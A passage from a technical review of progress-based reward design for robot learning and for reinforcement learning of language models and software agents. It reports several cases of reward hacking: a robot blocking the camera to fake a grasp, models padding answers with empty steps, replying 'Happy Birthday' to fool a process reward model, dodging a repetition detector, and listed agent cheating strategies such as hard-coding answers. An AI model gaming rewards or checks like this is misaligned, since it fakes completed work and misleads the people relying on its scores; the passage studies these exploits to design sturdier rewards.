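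Φ = (d₀ − d)/d₀, limited to between 0 and 1

The reward at each step is the change in Φ. Dividing by d₀ makes the total reward for arrival 1 wherever the objects start. If the old bulb starts 5 metres from the crate, carrying it to 1 metre away raises Φ to 0.8, and carrying it back out to 3 metres lowers Φ to 0.4. Beyond 5 metres Φ stays at 0, so the robot is not penalised for carrying the bulb farther away, or rewarded for bringing it back until it is within 5 metres again. The rewards around any loop still sum to zero. Bushuyeu and colleagues call this potential-based shaping, but their formula omits the discount factor γ. It is therefore a difference reward on a limited scale, and the usual guarantee applies only without discounting.

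Removing the old bulb from the socket requires a different measure, because the bulb starts at zero distance from the fixture and has to move away. Here Φ is the bulb's clearance from the socket divided by 10 centimetres, again capped at 1.

Over an episode, the progress rewards add up to the final Φ minus the first, so the total depends on where the episode ended and not on its best moment. Bushuyeu and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that under a record reward, which depends on the best moment, a robot that let the bulb fall just short of the crate would still have earned most of the reward for disposing of it. This example barely distinguishes the two rules, because a bulb that lands half a metre from the crate is still close to it, and the robot keeps 90% of the progress reward under their rule too. It loses the bonuses for disposal and full success and receives a penalty for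 the drop. The two rules differ if the robot brings the bulb close and then carries it away again.

A separate climbing task in the same benchmark does use a record reward, with a weight of 500 per metre of new height. A fall ends the episode and has a weight of −200. Leaving aside the smaller terms, a robot that gains more than 40 centimetres before it falls still earns a positive total reward.

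The robot receives each completion bonus only once, on the first step that meets its condition. A full episode can last 72,000 steps, and a new bulb stays in its socket once inserted. If the robot received the bonus of 5 for inserting the bulb on every step, it could then stand still for ten minutes and collect 150,000, whereas the total reward for a perfect run under the actual rules is at most 55.

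Unlike the training reward, the benchmark's evaluation score gives partial credit for the largest number of success conditions that held at any one moment. A policy of random movements therefore scored 0.33 on putting the bulb in the crate without ever succeeding. None of the three automatic policies that Bushuyeu and colleagues tested completed any subtask, but none had learned from these rewards, so the results don't show how well the reward design works.

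### Using the clock as a label

Fiatlux can calculate its distances because the simulator records the position of every object. With a real robot, a designer often has only videos of people or robots doing the task successfully. The usual method labels each frame with the fraction of the video's time that has passed. In a video of T frames, frame t gets the label t/T, so the halfway frame gets 0.5 and the last gets 1. A neural network, called a *progress model*, learns to predict these labels from the images and a written instruction. One minus its output serves as the error measure, so the robot's reward can be the increase in the model's output.

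The method needs no human labelling, but it treats elapsed time as progress. Suppose a demonstrator lifts a cup in five seconds, drops it, and needs ten more seconds to pick it up and put it on a shelf. The label just after the drop is about 0.35 and keeps rising, although the cup is back on the table. A model that learns this pattern rewards the robot for dropping the cup.

Using only flawless demonstrations removes the wrong labels, but the model then never sees a mistake, so its training doesn't determine what it will predict for one. It may have learned only that later frames score higher. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo et al., 2025) found signs of this shortcut. Its model normally receives position information for the first frame only. When the model was given the position of every frame, its predictions followed the order of frames in new successful videos more closely (the rank correlation rose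 from 0.79 to 0.85). But it became worse at ranking a policy's failed, nearly successful and successful attempts (the correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71). A model that ignored the images and only counted frames would get a perfect score on the first test, so a high score there is weak evidence that a model recognises progress.

*Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether a model's predictions fall when a robot loses progress. It uses 46 simulated runs in which a robot lost something it had achieved, such as its grip on a pot, and never recovered it. A model trained on time labels alone gave later frames a lower value than the frame just before the loss in only 42% of comparisons.

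### Adding mistakes to the training data

ReWiND simulates mistakes by playing parts of demonstration videos backwards. It picks a random frame i in a demonstration, cuts the video there and attaches the preceding frames in reverse order, with labels that fall from i/T. If the cut comes just after the robot has grasped a cup, the new video appears to show the robot reaching for the cup, grasping it and letting go. Without these clips, the correlation for ranking a policy's attempts fell from 0.82 to 0.56.

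After an hour of practice on a real two-armed robot, average success over five tasks rose from 12% to 68%. The reward at each step was the predicted level of progress, not the change in it. The robot also received a bonus when a person judged that it had succeeded, which ended the attempt. Such a reward can favour waiting near the goal. At γ = 0.99 and with no time limit, staying at a predicted progress of 0.9 earns a discounted return of 90, so the bonus would have to be about that large to make finishing worthwhile. The bonus and the limited length of attempts were evidently enough in these experiments.

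Reversed clips can show only situations that occurred in the original video. For example, a reversed grasp ends with the cup standing where it started, so it doesn't show a cup lying on its side behind the stove.

Time labels are also inconsistent when demonstrators work at different speeds. If one has grasped the object after 2 seconds of 10 and another after 8 seconds of 16, the same situation gets the labels 0.2 and 0.5. Stage labels fix this by tying the numbers to steps of the task. *SARM* (2025) aligns its progress labels with annotated stages and estimates a continuous value for each frame. It contrasts this with an earlier method whose reward rises in steps and works poorly on runs that progress at different speeds. *SARM2* (2026) notes that annotating stages takes work for every new task, and it replaces task-specific stages with a set of basic actions that many tasks share.

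*Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also starts from stages. People mark the key moments in each demonstration, and each stage between them covers an equal share of the progress scale. The model takes images from before and after a change and predicts the relative change in progress. A gain is divided by the progress that was left to make, so going from 0.6 to 0.8 counts as 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. A loss is divided by the progress already made, so going from 0.6 to 0.3 counts as −0.5. Adding up plain differences could push the estimate above 1 as errors accumulate, but a relative gain can add no more than the progress that is left.

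Tan and colleagues worry that a policy will wander into situations unlike anything in the training data, where the model might give high values for no good reason. As an optional safeguard, they estimate progress once by comparison with the start and once by comparison with the goal. If the two estimates disagree, the system gives the new evidence less weight:

w = exp(−α · (difference/average)²)

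With α = 1 and estimates of 0.9 and 0.1, the weight is about 0.08, so the running estimate hardly moves. This blocks real falls in progress as well as false rises. If the robot drops the cup and it rolls somewhere unfamiliar, the estimate stays near its old value and the robot receives almost no penalty. The check also fails if both estimates are wrong in the same direction, which is plausible because the same network produces both.

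Robotics has plenty of real failures, but nobody knows what progress value to give each frame of a failed attempt. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on time labels from good demonstrations and on comparisons, where it predicts which of two videos shows the task done better. A failed attempt can therefore be used without progress labels by pairing it with a successful one. The training set has over a million runs from 21 kinds of robot and includes reversed clips. Every video in a comparison has eight frames, so the model can't use length as a clue.

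However, a comparison between whole runs doesn't show where a mistake happened. A failed run may have gone well until its last second, and a successful one may include a drop and a recovery. A robot rewarded for the change in predicted progress needs the model's predictions to be accurate at individual moments.

### Comparing moments within one run

Event2Reward supplies that information without asking anyone for a percentage. When a cup slips from the gripper and lands on the table, it's hard to say how much progress remains, but there is clearly less than before. Annotators therefore mark events in real runs and point to the moments to compare. There are four kinds:

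- In a *stall*, progress stays about the same for a while.
- In a *regression and recovery*, the robot loses something it had achieved and later gets it back.
- In a run with *no further progress*, nothing after a certain moment improves on it.
- In an *unrecovered regression*, the loss lasts until the end of the recording.

For a drop and recovery, let pₐ be the model's prediction just before the drop, pᵣ its prediction after the recovery, and p(t) its prediction at a moment in between. The loss that training tries to reduce is

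[p(t) − min(pₐ, pᵣ) + m]², or zero if the bracket is negative

The margin m is 0.1, or half the smaller reference value if that is less. Suppose the model predicts 0.60 before the drop, 0.55 while the cup is on the table and 0.58 after the recovery. The bracket is then 0.55 − 0.58 + 0.1 = 0.07, and the loss is 0.0049. The loss reaches zero once the middle prediction falls to 0.48. It changes only the middle prediction, so training can't reduce it by raising the other two. The margin is meant to make the middle prediction clearly lower, and is not an estimate of how much progress the drop undid.

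The other events have similar losses. For a stall, the loss allows predictions within 0.02 of the reference. When a run makes no further progress, the loss penalises any prediction above the reference. For an unrecovered regression, it requires the prediction to fall by at least 0.1. Successful runs without events still get time labels, which set the overall scale.

The annotations cover about 73,000 usable real-robot runs from about 99,000 records. Nearly two thirds of these runs are failures. A language model (GPT-5.6 Sol) and human annotators marked the events independently. They agreed on the main category for 88% of the runs in one subset of 8,146, and reviewers settled most of the conflicts.

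During policy learning the progress model stays fixed, and the robot's reward is

task reward + β · [γp(t+1) − p(t)]

with β = 1. This is potential-based shaping with predicted progress as the potential. If the prediction falls from 0.60 to 0.48 when the cup drops and rises to 0.58 when the robot picks it up again, the robot loses about 0.12 and regains 0.10. With a model whose prediction drifts up to 0.65 during the drop, it would earn 0.05 for dropping the cup.

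Nie and colleagues set the potential to zero when an episode ends, and in simulation they do so even when time runs out, as Grześ recommended. A robot that times out at a predicted progress of 0.9 loses the whole 0.9, whereas in Fiatlux it would keep the credit for getting close. Because the potential ends at zero, the shaping theorem applies, so a mistaken progress model can slow learning but can't make a wrong policy the best one, as it could with a level reward such as ReWiND's.

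### Does better supervision train better robots?

Nie and colleagues first tested this on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks such as putting a wine bottle on a rack. A large pretrained policy proposes the robot's movements, and reinforcement learning adds corrections to them. The comparison covers 40 tasks in four groups, with five training runs per task. All three progress models supply the potential for the same kind of shaping. The table gives percentage success rates at the end of the training budget, and the last column is the plain average of the other four.

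| Reward | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 36.80 | 47.40 | 66.36 | 26.84 | 44.35 |
| Robo-Dopamine | 36.72 | 57.56 | 64.00 | 31.72 | 47.50 |
| Robometer | 34.04 | 60.56 | 56.44 | 40.88 | 47.98 |
| Event2Reward | 46.92 | 72.16 | 76.32 | 54.64 | 62.51 |

Event2Reward beats the sparse task reward by 18.16 points. Robometer and Robo-Dopamine gain less than 4 points on average, and on two groups of tasks they do no better than a robot trained without a progress reward. Robometer lowers the robot's score on the Goal tasks by 10 points. The comparison with Robo-Dopamine is uneven because Robo-Dopamine adapted to each task from one demonstration, while Event2Reward and Robometer shared 200 runs for each group of ten tasks.

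The models also differ in size, data and design, so we can't tell from the table whether the event comparisons made the difference. Nie and colleagues tested this in a smaller experiment. They took one model trained on time labels, continued its training in several ways, and used each version to train policies on four LIBERO-10 tasks. The learning score is the success rate averaged over all of training. The next column gives the share of comparisons in which the model lowered its prediction after an unrecovered loss, and the last gives the typical gap between its highest and lowest prediction in a run.

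| Continued training | Learning score | Predictions lowered after a loss | Range of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time labels | 19.6% | 41.6% | 0.593 |
| Time labels and preferences between runs | 19.4% | 48.6% | 0.568 |
| Event comparisons | 8.3% | 58.9% | 0.002 |
| Time labels and event comparisons | 36.7% | 54.5% | 0.510 |

Training with preferences didn't help, although the version that used them picked the successful run of a pair 95% of the time. This supports the argument that judging whole runs is a different skill from judging moments. The model trained on event comparisons alone did worst. It got the direction right most often, but its predictions were all close to zero, so a correct judgement barely changed the robot's reward. As a check, Nie and colleagues also trained a version on the same mixture of data with the event loss switched off, which scored 19.1%.

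The third column also shows that even the version that trained the best policies failed to lower its prediction after a clear loss in 46% of the comparisons. The full model had far more training and may do better, but Nie and colleagues report this measurement only for the smaller versions.

The large annotated collection may matter less than the idea of learning from event annotations. On the Object tasks, a version not trained on the collection reached 70.1%, compared with 72.2% for the full version and 47.4% for the task reward alone. Both versions learned from event annotations on the target tasks. Training on the collection raised the average learning score by 3.4 points, but the 95% interval runs from −2.5 to 9.2.

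On real robots, Nie and colleagues gave each policy 30 minutes to learn, including time spent resetting the scene. Three of the six tasks were precise insertions (a plug, a memory module and a network cable), and three involved handling objects, such as stacking bowls. For each task and reward, they trained three policies and tested each one 20 times.

| Reward | Insertion | Object handling |
|---|---|---|
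| Task reward only | 23.3% | 66.7% |
| Robometer | 37.8% | 81.7% |
| Event2Reward | 60.0% | 90.0% |

Adapting each progress model to a task used five successful and five imperfect runs, and a person took about a minute to mark the events in the imperfect ones. The insertion result is fairly large but comes from only nine trained policies per reward. In one further run with each reward, the robot needed 15 minutes to insert the plug ten times in a row with Event2Reward and about 45 minutes with the task reward alone.

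### Can a policy fool the model?

One known case of a robot exploiting a learned reward involves a model of human preferences rather than of progress. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents with a reward model learned from people's comparisons of short video clips. OpenAI described a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object, which made it look to the people watching as if it were grasping the object.

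A progress model with only one camera view could make the same mistake. Event2Reward used only the main camera in the LIBERO experiments. Robo-Dopamine combines several views, including one from the wrist, which should make it harder to fool.

How much the robot gains by blocking the view depends on the reward. Suppose blocking the view with its gripper raises the predicted progress from 0.5 to 0.9. With a level reward, the robot earns an extra 0.4 on every step while it keeps its gripper there. With potential-based shaping, it earns about 0.4 once and loses it by the end of the episode. A policy may still learn the trick early in training, because the loss doesn't follow until after the immediate gain.

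The success rates don't show whether this happened. The simulator or a person judges success, so a policy that gets high predicted progress without completing the task is counted as a failure, just like one that has learned nothing. Nie and colleagues don't report how often a run failed while its predicted progress was high. Their real robots also trained for only half an hour, which is little time for a policy to start exploiting flaws in a fixed model. Every robot also received the true task reward, so the experiments don't show what would happen if the progress model were also used to determine when the task was finished.

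A direct test would be to train policies for much longer, record predicted progress alongside the true outcome, and inspect the runs where the prediction stays high until the end but the task fails. Total reward would be the wrong measure because the shaping rewards cancel over an episode.

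## Progress rewards for language models and software agents

When a language model writes a solution to a maths problem, a program can check the final answer and give a *success reward* of 1 or 0. This reward doesn't identify which steps helped, so researchers train a *process reward model*, a neural network that scores the latest step of a solution, given the problem and the steps so far. It resembles the progress models for robots, but it usually estimates whether a step is correct, and a correct step may not bring the solution any closer.

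### Why extra steps earn extra reward

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a process reward model without human labels. They had a language model finish the problem eight times from each step of a sample solution, and labelled the step correct if any attempt reached the right answer. A useless step can easily pass this test, because the model can ignore it and still solve the problem.

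They then used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on the sum of its step scores plus 5 for a right answer. The scores lie between 0 and 1, so another step never lowers the total. With a level reward of −E, every further step short of the goal does lower it. Yet the two rewards can differ by only a constant, as when the score is 1 − E. Adding a constant to every step would not change which runs score best if all runs had the same length, but here the model decides when to stop.

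The model learned to earn more reward by adding empty steps to its responses. Asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it began with sensible steps that scored above 0.9, then added steps containing a single word or an emoji. The step "nothing" scored 0.13. At that rate, 39 empty steps earn more reward than a right answer, and the whole response earned 146. After one pass through the training data, the model solved 11.2% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, down from 24.9% before training. A version trained on the success reward alone solved 30.6%.

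A fixed penalty per step doesn't reliably stop a model from padding its solutions, because a filler step still raises the total reward if its score exceeds the penalty. When Gao and colleagues added repeated or meaningless steps to correct solutions, a reward with a length penalty was often still higher for the padded version.

### Subtracting the next score

Gao and colleagues' first repair, *Delta*, gives each step its own score minus the score of the next step. The second-to-last step keeps its whole score, and the last step gets 0 because the success reward already covers it. Here is how this works for a solution of four steps, leaving out the success reward:

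| Step | Score | Delta reward | Sum from this step on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 (last) | not used | 0 | 0 |

Each step's reward is its own score minus the next step's, so a step followed by a better one gets a negative reward, as in a progress reward with the sign reversed. But a policy gradient uses the sum of rewards from each step on, and without discounting, these differences add up to the step's own score. Each step therefore gets credit for its own score and for the final answer, but not for the scores of later steps, as if the discount factor were 0 for the scores and 1 for the success reward. Subtracting the previous score instead would give every step credit for the last score, which adds little when a program already checks the answer.

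Delta limits the reward for padding but doesn't completely remove the incentive to pad. A filler step just before the end earns its own score, while ending immediately earns 0. Delta deducts the same amount from the previous step's reward, but the model has already written that step.

The second repair, *Clip*, closes this gap. It subtracts a threshold from every score and replaces any positive result with 0, so a good step receives a reward of 0 and a poor one receives a negative reward.

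| Reward for Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| Success only | 30.58% |
| Success and summed step scores | 11.16% |
| Success and Clip | 30.30% |
| Success and Delta | 30.68% |
| Success, Clip and Delta | 31.44% |

Either repair alone undoes the damage, but does not do noticeably better than the success reward. Combining them gains 0.9 points, which is modest given the computation needed to train and run a second model. Gao and colleagues found that the combination beat the success reward on every measure but one across six models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

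### Counting only the worst step

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) attributes the problem to summing the step scores. Its process reward model learned from human judgements of individual steps and can give negative scores. In one response from the training runs, the language model spent three steps thinking about how to approach the problem and six trying to solve it, making several mistakes. The scores for the nine steps add up to 2.54, but the first three add up to 2.71, so the language model would have received a higher total by stopping before it tried to solve the problem.

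The sum of scores from each step onward is positive for all three thinking steps and negative for all six solution steps, including a correct one that scored 0.90. The training update therefore makes thinking steps more likely and solution steps less likely.

Cheng and colleagues' method, PURE, replaces the sum with the minimum. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its return, and later steps get 0. In the example, the worst score is −0.70 at the seventh step, so the first seven steps become less likely. To avoid rewriting the training code, they multiply each score r by a weight proportional to exp(−r/T), with the weights adding to 1. When T is small, nearly all the weight falls on the lowest score, so the ordinary sum of the weighted scores is close to the minimum.

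Training was much more stable with the minimum than with summed scores. With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25, whether or not the model also received a success reward. By step 80, the model's average accuracy on five maths benchmarks was about 30%, down from 39.5% before training. With the minimum, training remained stable for over 200 steps. The best saved version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 49.3% when trained only on step scores and 48.3% when trained only on the success reward. On one benchmark, training on step scores reached the same accuracy as training on the success reward in about 30% as many steps.

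But the minimum only delayed the exploitation. At about training step 270, the reward that the model trained on step scores alone received from the process reward model began to climb, while its accuracy fell sharply. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every experiment without a success reward. The model had learned to reply "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or to give no answer at all. They explain that the process reward model reads from left to right, so its score for a harmless opening doesn't reflect that nothing follows.

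Using the minimum may itself encourage such answers, because a model can avoid a low minimum by leaving out the hard part. In the nine-step example, the three thinking steps alone have a minimum of 0.75, while the full attempt has a minimum of −0.70.

To prevent the collapse, Cheng and colleagues provided the right answers for about 800 of the 8,000 training problems and added a success reward on those. Training then remained stable, and average accuracy across the five benchmarks rose to 53.3%. Nearly all of this gain comes from one benchmark, AMC23, where accuracy was 82.5% with both rewards and 60.0% with either one alone. On the other four benchmarks, accuracy averaged 46.0% with both rewards, 45.4% with step scores alone and 45.3% with the success reward alone. The results are therefore stronger evidence that a few checked answers prevent collapse than that they make the model better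 at maths.

One version of the training system subtracted an average score at every step. This penalised responses with more steps, so the model learned to put its whole response into one step. In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores, and the model began to produce long, repetitive responses that still ended in the right answer. The answer checker accepted them, and training collapsed within five updates. Giving no reward to responses that a repetition detector caught helped little, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed.

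A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), lists reasoning without solving the problem, using too few steps and meaningless repetition among the common exploits. It cites Gao and Cheng's papers for these exploits, so it isn't independent evidence of how common they are.

### Progress as a change in the chance of success

Setlur and colleagues, in *Rewarding Progress* (2024), changed what the step score measures. They use a second language model, the *prover*, which tries to finish the solution from any point. The reward for a step is

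(prover's success rate after the step) − (prover's success rate before the step)

This is a difference reward whose error is the prover's chance of failing. A filler step that leaves that chance unchanged earns 0, even if it is correct. Running the prover many times at every step would be slow, so a trained model, called a *process advantage verifier*, predicts the change instead.

The choice of prover determines how informative the reward is. Suppose a helpful step raises a weak prover's success rate from 1% to 2% and a moderately good prover's from 30% to 60%, while an excellent prover succeeds 99% of the time with or without the step. The reward is 0.01 with the weak prover, 0.30 with the moderately good one and 0 with the excellent one. Setlur and colleagues point out that a strong prover can complete the solution after a good step or a poor one, so both steps earn a reward of 0.

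Using the model in training as its own prover would be simpler, but it would only lengthen the expected update without changing its direction. The change in the model's own success rate after a step is the advantage of that step, and a policy gradient on the success reward already weights each step by its advantage. The added reward could still reduce noise, but when a model almost always fails, its success rate barely changes from step to step, which leaves it little to learn from. A different prover's success rate can rise after a useful step even if the trained model cannot yet build on that step. However, it can also rise, and so reward the model, when the model starts a method that only the prover can complete.

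Even a well-chosen prover matters only if each step gets credit for its own change alone, because changes summed without discounting cancel.

In one set of experiments, reinforcement learning with a progress reward was five to six times as sample-efficient as with a reward from a model that scores only finished answers, and accuracy was more than 6% higher.

### When every attempt fails

Software agents need intermediate rewards even more than models that write a single answer. An agent may run dozens of commands before it submits anything, and on a hard task it may fail every attempt. *TEV* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) discusses several attempts to provide such rewards. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) is one of several methods that use learned or judged scores for each step. *LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) instead computes the reward each turn from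 how close a database is to its target state.

TEV also computes progress exactly, and its main purpose is to fix a weakness of group-normalised training. In *group-relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), the model makes G attempts at the same task. The advantage of attempt i is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

(Rᵢ − average of the group) / (standard deviation of the group + a tiny constant)

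The group average replaces a learned baseline. If one of eight attempts succeeds, it gets an advantage of about 2.6 and each failure gets about −0.38, even a failure that was one command away from success. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

If a model solves a task with probability p, the chance that all G attempts in a group fail is (1 − p)ᴳ. With G = 8, this is 66% at p = 0.05 and 92% at p = 0.01. These figures are calculated for a single task, and larger groups lower them. Hu and colleagues used 24 attempts per task in their own training, which lowers the chance to 29% at p = 0.05. But some tasks are far harder than others, and a larger group does not help with a task that the model never solves.

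### Scoring the workspace after every turn

Hu and colleagues create each task backwards from its solution so that they can measure progress exactly. A program generates a complete and correct set of data, such as the customers, products and sales of a shop. It writes this data to files and damages them in known ways, for example by deleting records or adding duplicates. The agent sees only the damaged files and must produce a clean database, while the scoring program has the original data. The collection contains 1,170 such tasks in seven areas of computing and mathematics.

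The progress score Φ runs from 0 to 1 and is a weighted sum of checkpoint scores. For the shop, the checkpoints include having the right table structure, loading the sales records and calculating the totals. The scorer gives each checkpoint partial credit, but never more than the lowest score among the checkpoints it depends on. Correct totals therefore earn nothing if the sales table they depend on is wrong.

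After each turn, the agent's reward is 0.25 times the change in Φ. If it submits a workspace that passes the final check, it also gets 1. Φ is 0 at the start, so a run totals

(1 if it passes, otherwise 0) + 0.25 × final Φ

An agent that destroys finished work and rebuilds it gains nothing. An agent also can't inflate its starting error, a risk SCoRe had to avoid, because the task fixes that error before the agent acts.

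Hu and colleagues tested whether progress scores give GRPO something to learn from. They ran a 27-billion-parameter model, before and after training, in groups of eight attempts on 12 versions of the shop task. All 192 attempts failed, so GRPO would have learned nothing from the success reward in any of the 24 groups. The progress scores differed within every group, with runs ending at values such as 0.05, 0.26, 0.69 and 0.90.

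The progress reward does not teach the agent to submit its files, because Φ measures only their state. In the same data, half of the attempts came from the trained model, which never both finished a database and submitted it. In one group, an attempt reached a progress score of 1 but ran out of room before submitting, so it earned 0.25 instead of 1.25.

### Why TEV gives up policy invariance

Potential-based shaping would set the final potential to zero, so the attempts in a group of failures would again all have the same total reward. Hu and colleagues therefore keep the final 0.25Φ, knowing that this changes the objective.

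It doesn't change which single run is best, because a run that passes earns 1.25 and a run that fails earns at most 0.25. But a policy that acts at random produces a mixture of runs. If it passes with probability p, and its failed runs end with average progress Φ̄, its expected reward is

1.25p + 0.25(1 − p)Φ̄

A policy that passes 15% of the time and otherwise achieves almost nothing (Φ̄ = 0.1) earns about 0.209, while one that never passes but usually gets close (Φ̄ = 0.9) earns about 0.225. Training would therefore favour the second policy, even though it never succeeds.

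Hu and colleagues work out how far this can go. The extreme case is a less successful policy whose failures are all nearly complete and a more successful one whose failures are all empty. If the lower success rate is p₁ and the higher is p₂, the less successful policy can come out ahead only when

p₂ − p₁ < 0.2(1 − p₁)

The gap in success rates must therefore be below 20 percentage points. That limit offers little protection on hard tasks. The untrained 27B model solved only about 3% of the training tasks, and a policy that solved none would still score higher than that model if it raised the average progress of failed attempts from 0.26 to 0.41. Hu and colleagues reply that any such distortion would appear in the pass rates they report.

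Keeping the final progress score also brings back a problem that Shang and colleagues found with partial credit, in which a policy settles on a mediocre result it can already reach easily. If GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the factor of 0.25 cancels in a group where every attempt fails, and the progress score becomes the entire objective. Hu and colleagues cite Yu Wang's *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), in which agents trained with GRPO collapsed because the extra reward that dominated in such groups didn't match the task.

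### Rewarding the change or the level

Hu and colleagues compared reward designs by training a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 264 of the easier tasks. They tested it on 18 computing and maths tasks from the Agents' Last Exam benchmark, with five attempts at each. The mean score includes partial credit, but a task counts as solved only if the agent completes it fully.

| Reward | Mean score | Solved, per attempt | Solved within five attempts | GPU-hours per training step |
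|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.06 | – |
| Success only | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 16.7 |
| Change in Φ, baseline for each turn | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 9.0 |
| Change in Φ, one baseline for all turns | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 10.9 |
| Level of Φ | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 9.7 |

The second row from the bottom reports a test of how the baseline is computed. Less progress remains late in a run, so the sum of later rewards tends to be smaller. With one baseline for all turns, late turns look worse than early ones even when the agent has chosen well. Hu and colleagues prefer to compare each turn only with the same turn in the other attempts.

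All three progress rewards raised the mean score by about the same amount, so the change reward had no advantage over the level reward on that measure. The mean score also gives partial credit, much as the progress rewards do, so it can rise without the agent completing more tasks. The rate of full solutions per attempt hardly changed (0.07 against 0.06, or about one more success in 90 attempts).

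The change reward leads by 0.11 to 0.06 in the share of tasks solved within five attempts, a difference of one task (two solved instead of one). The agent trained with the other version of the change reward solved only one. Hu and colleagues list a single random seed for their training runs, so another run could easily erase the difference.

The comparison with the level reward also changes both the reward and γ. The level version used γ = 0, so each turn got credit only for the state it produced, while the change versions used γ = 1. At γ = 0 the two rewards have the same expected gradient, so a real difference between these runs might come from whether each turn also gets credit for later rewards.

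Hu and colleagues say, without giving figures, that the level reward produced longer runs and that more runs used up their available text before submitting. They attribute this to repeated rewards for staying in a high-scoring state. The discount factor could also explain this, because at γ = 0 no turn gets credit for a later successful submission.

The reduction in computation is clearer. Each training step took almost twice as many GPU-hours for the model trained on success alone. Hu and colleagues discard any group in which all attempts receive the same reward and draw new groups until they have eight useful ones. The model trained on success alone therefore still got enough useful groups, but it presumably had to make many more attempts to find them.

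The larger 27B model improved more. On the same benchmark, it succeeded in 16% of attempts, up from 12%, and solved five of the 18 tasks within five attempts, up from three. On 18 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, which Hu and colleagues didn't target in training, its success rate per attempt rose from 4% to 10%. They say the advantage over the success reward is greater at this size, but their results tables compare the 27B model only with its untrained version. The improvement could therefore come largely from the new tasks.

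### Fourteen ways to cheat

Before accepting a task, Hu and colleagues test it against 14 cheating strategies. These include submitting empty files, copying the input, producing correctly formatted files with almost no content, hard-coding the answer to one version of the task and looking for the hidden solution. Each strategy must score exactly 0 on both the final check and the progress score. Hu and colleagues also require Φ to rise along a correct solution and fall when the agent undoes finished work. The program that calculates Φ shares no code with the one that performs the final check, so a bug in one doesn't automatically affect the other.

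This is better protection than the process reward models had. An exact comparison with the correct data won't give credit to "Happy Birthday", and Φ reaches 1 only when the workspace passes the final check. But in a group where every attempt fails, an agent can gain from cheating without a perfect score, because any undeserved increase in Φ makes its attempt look better than the others.

The 14 strategies are also fixed in advance, while a model in training tries thousands of variations and repeats whatever earns more reward. The probes start from the untouched workspace, where the rule about prerequisites can hide a weakness. For example, if an agent writes a quality report without checking anything, the report may score 0 only because the tables it depends on are missing. Once the agent has built those tables properly, the same invented report might earn credit. Running the probes from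 partly finished workspaces would test for this.
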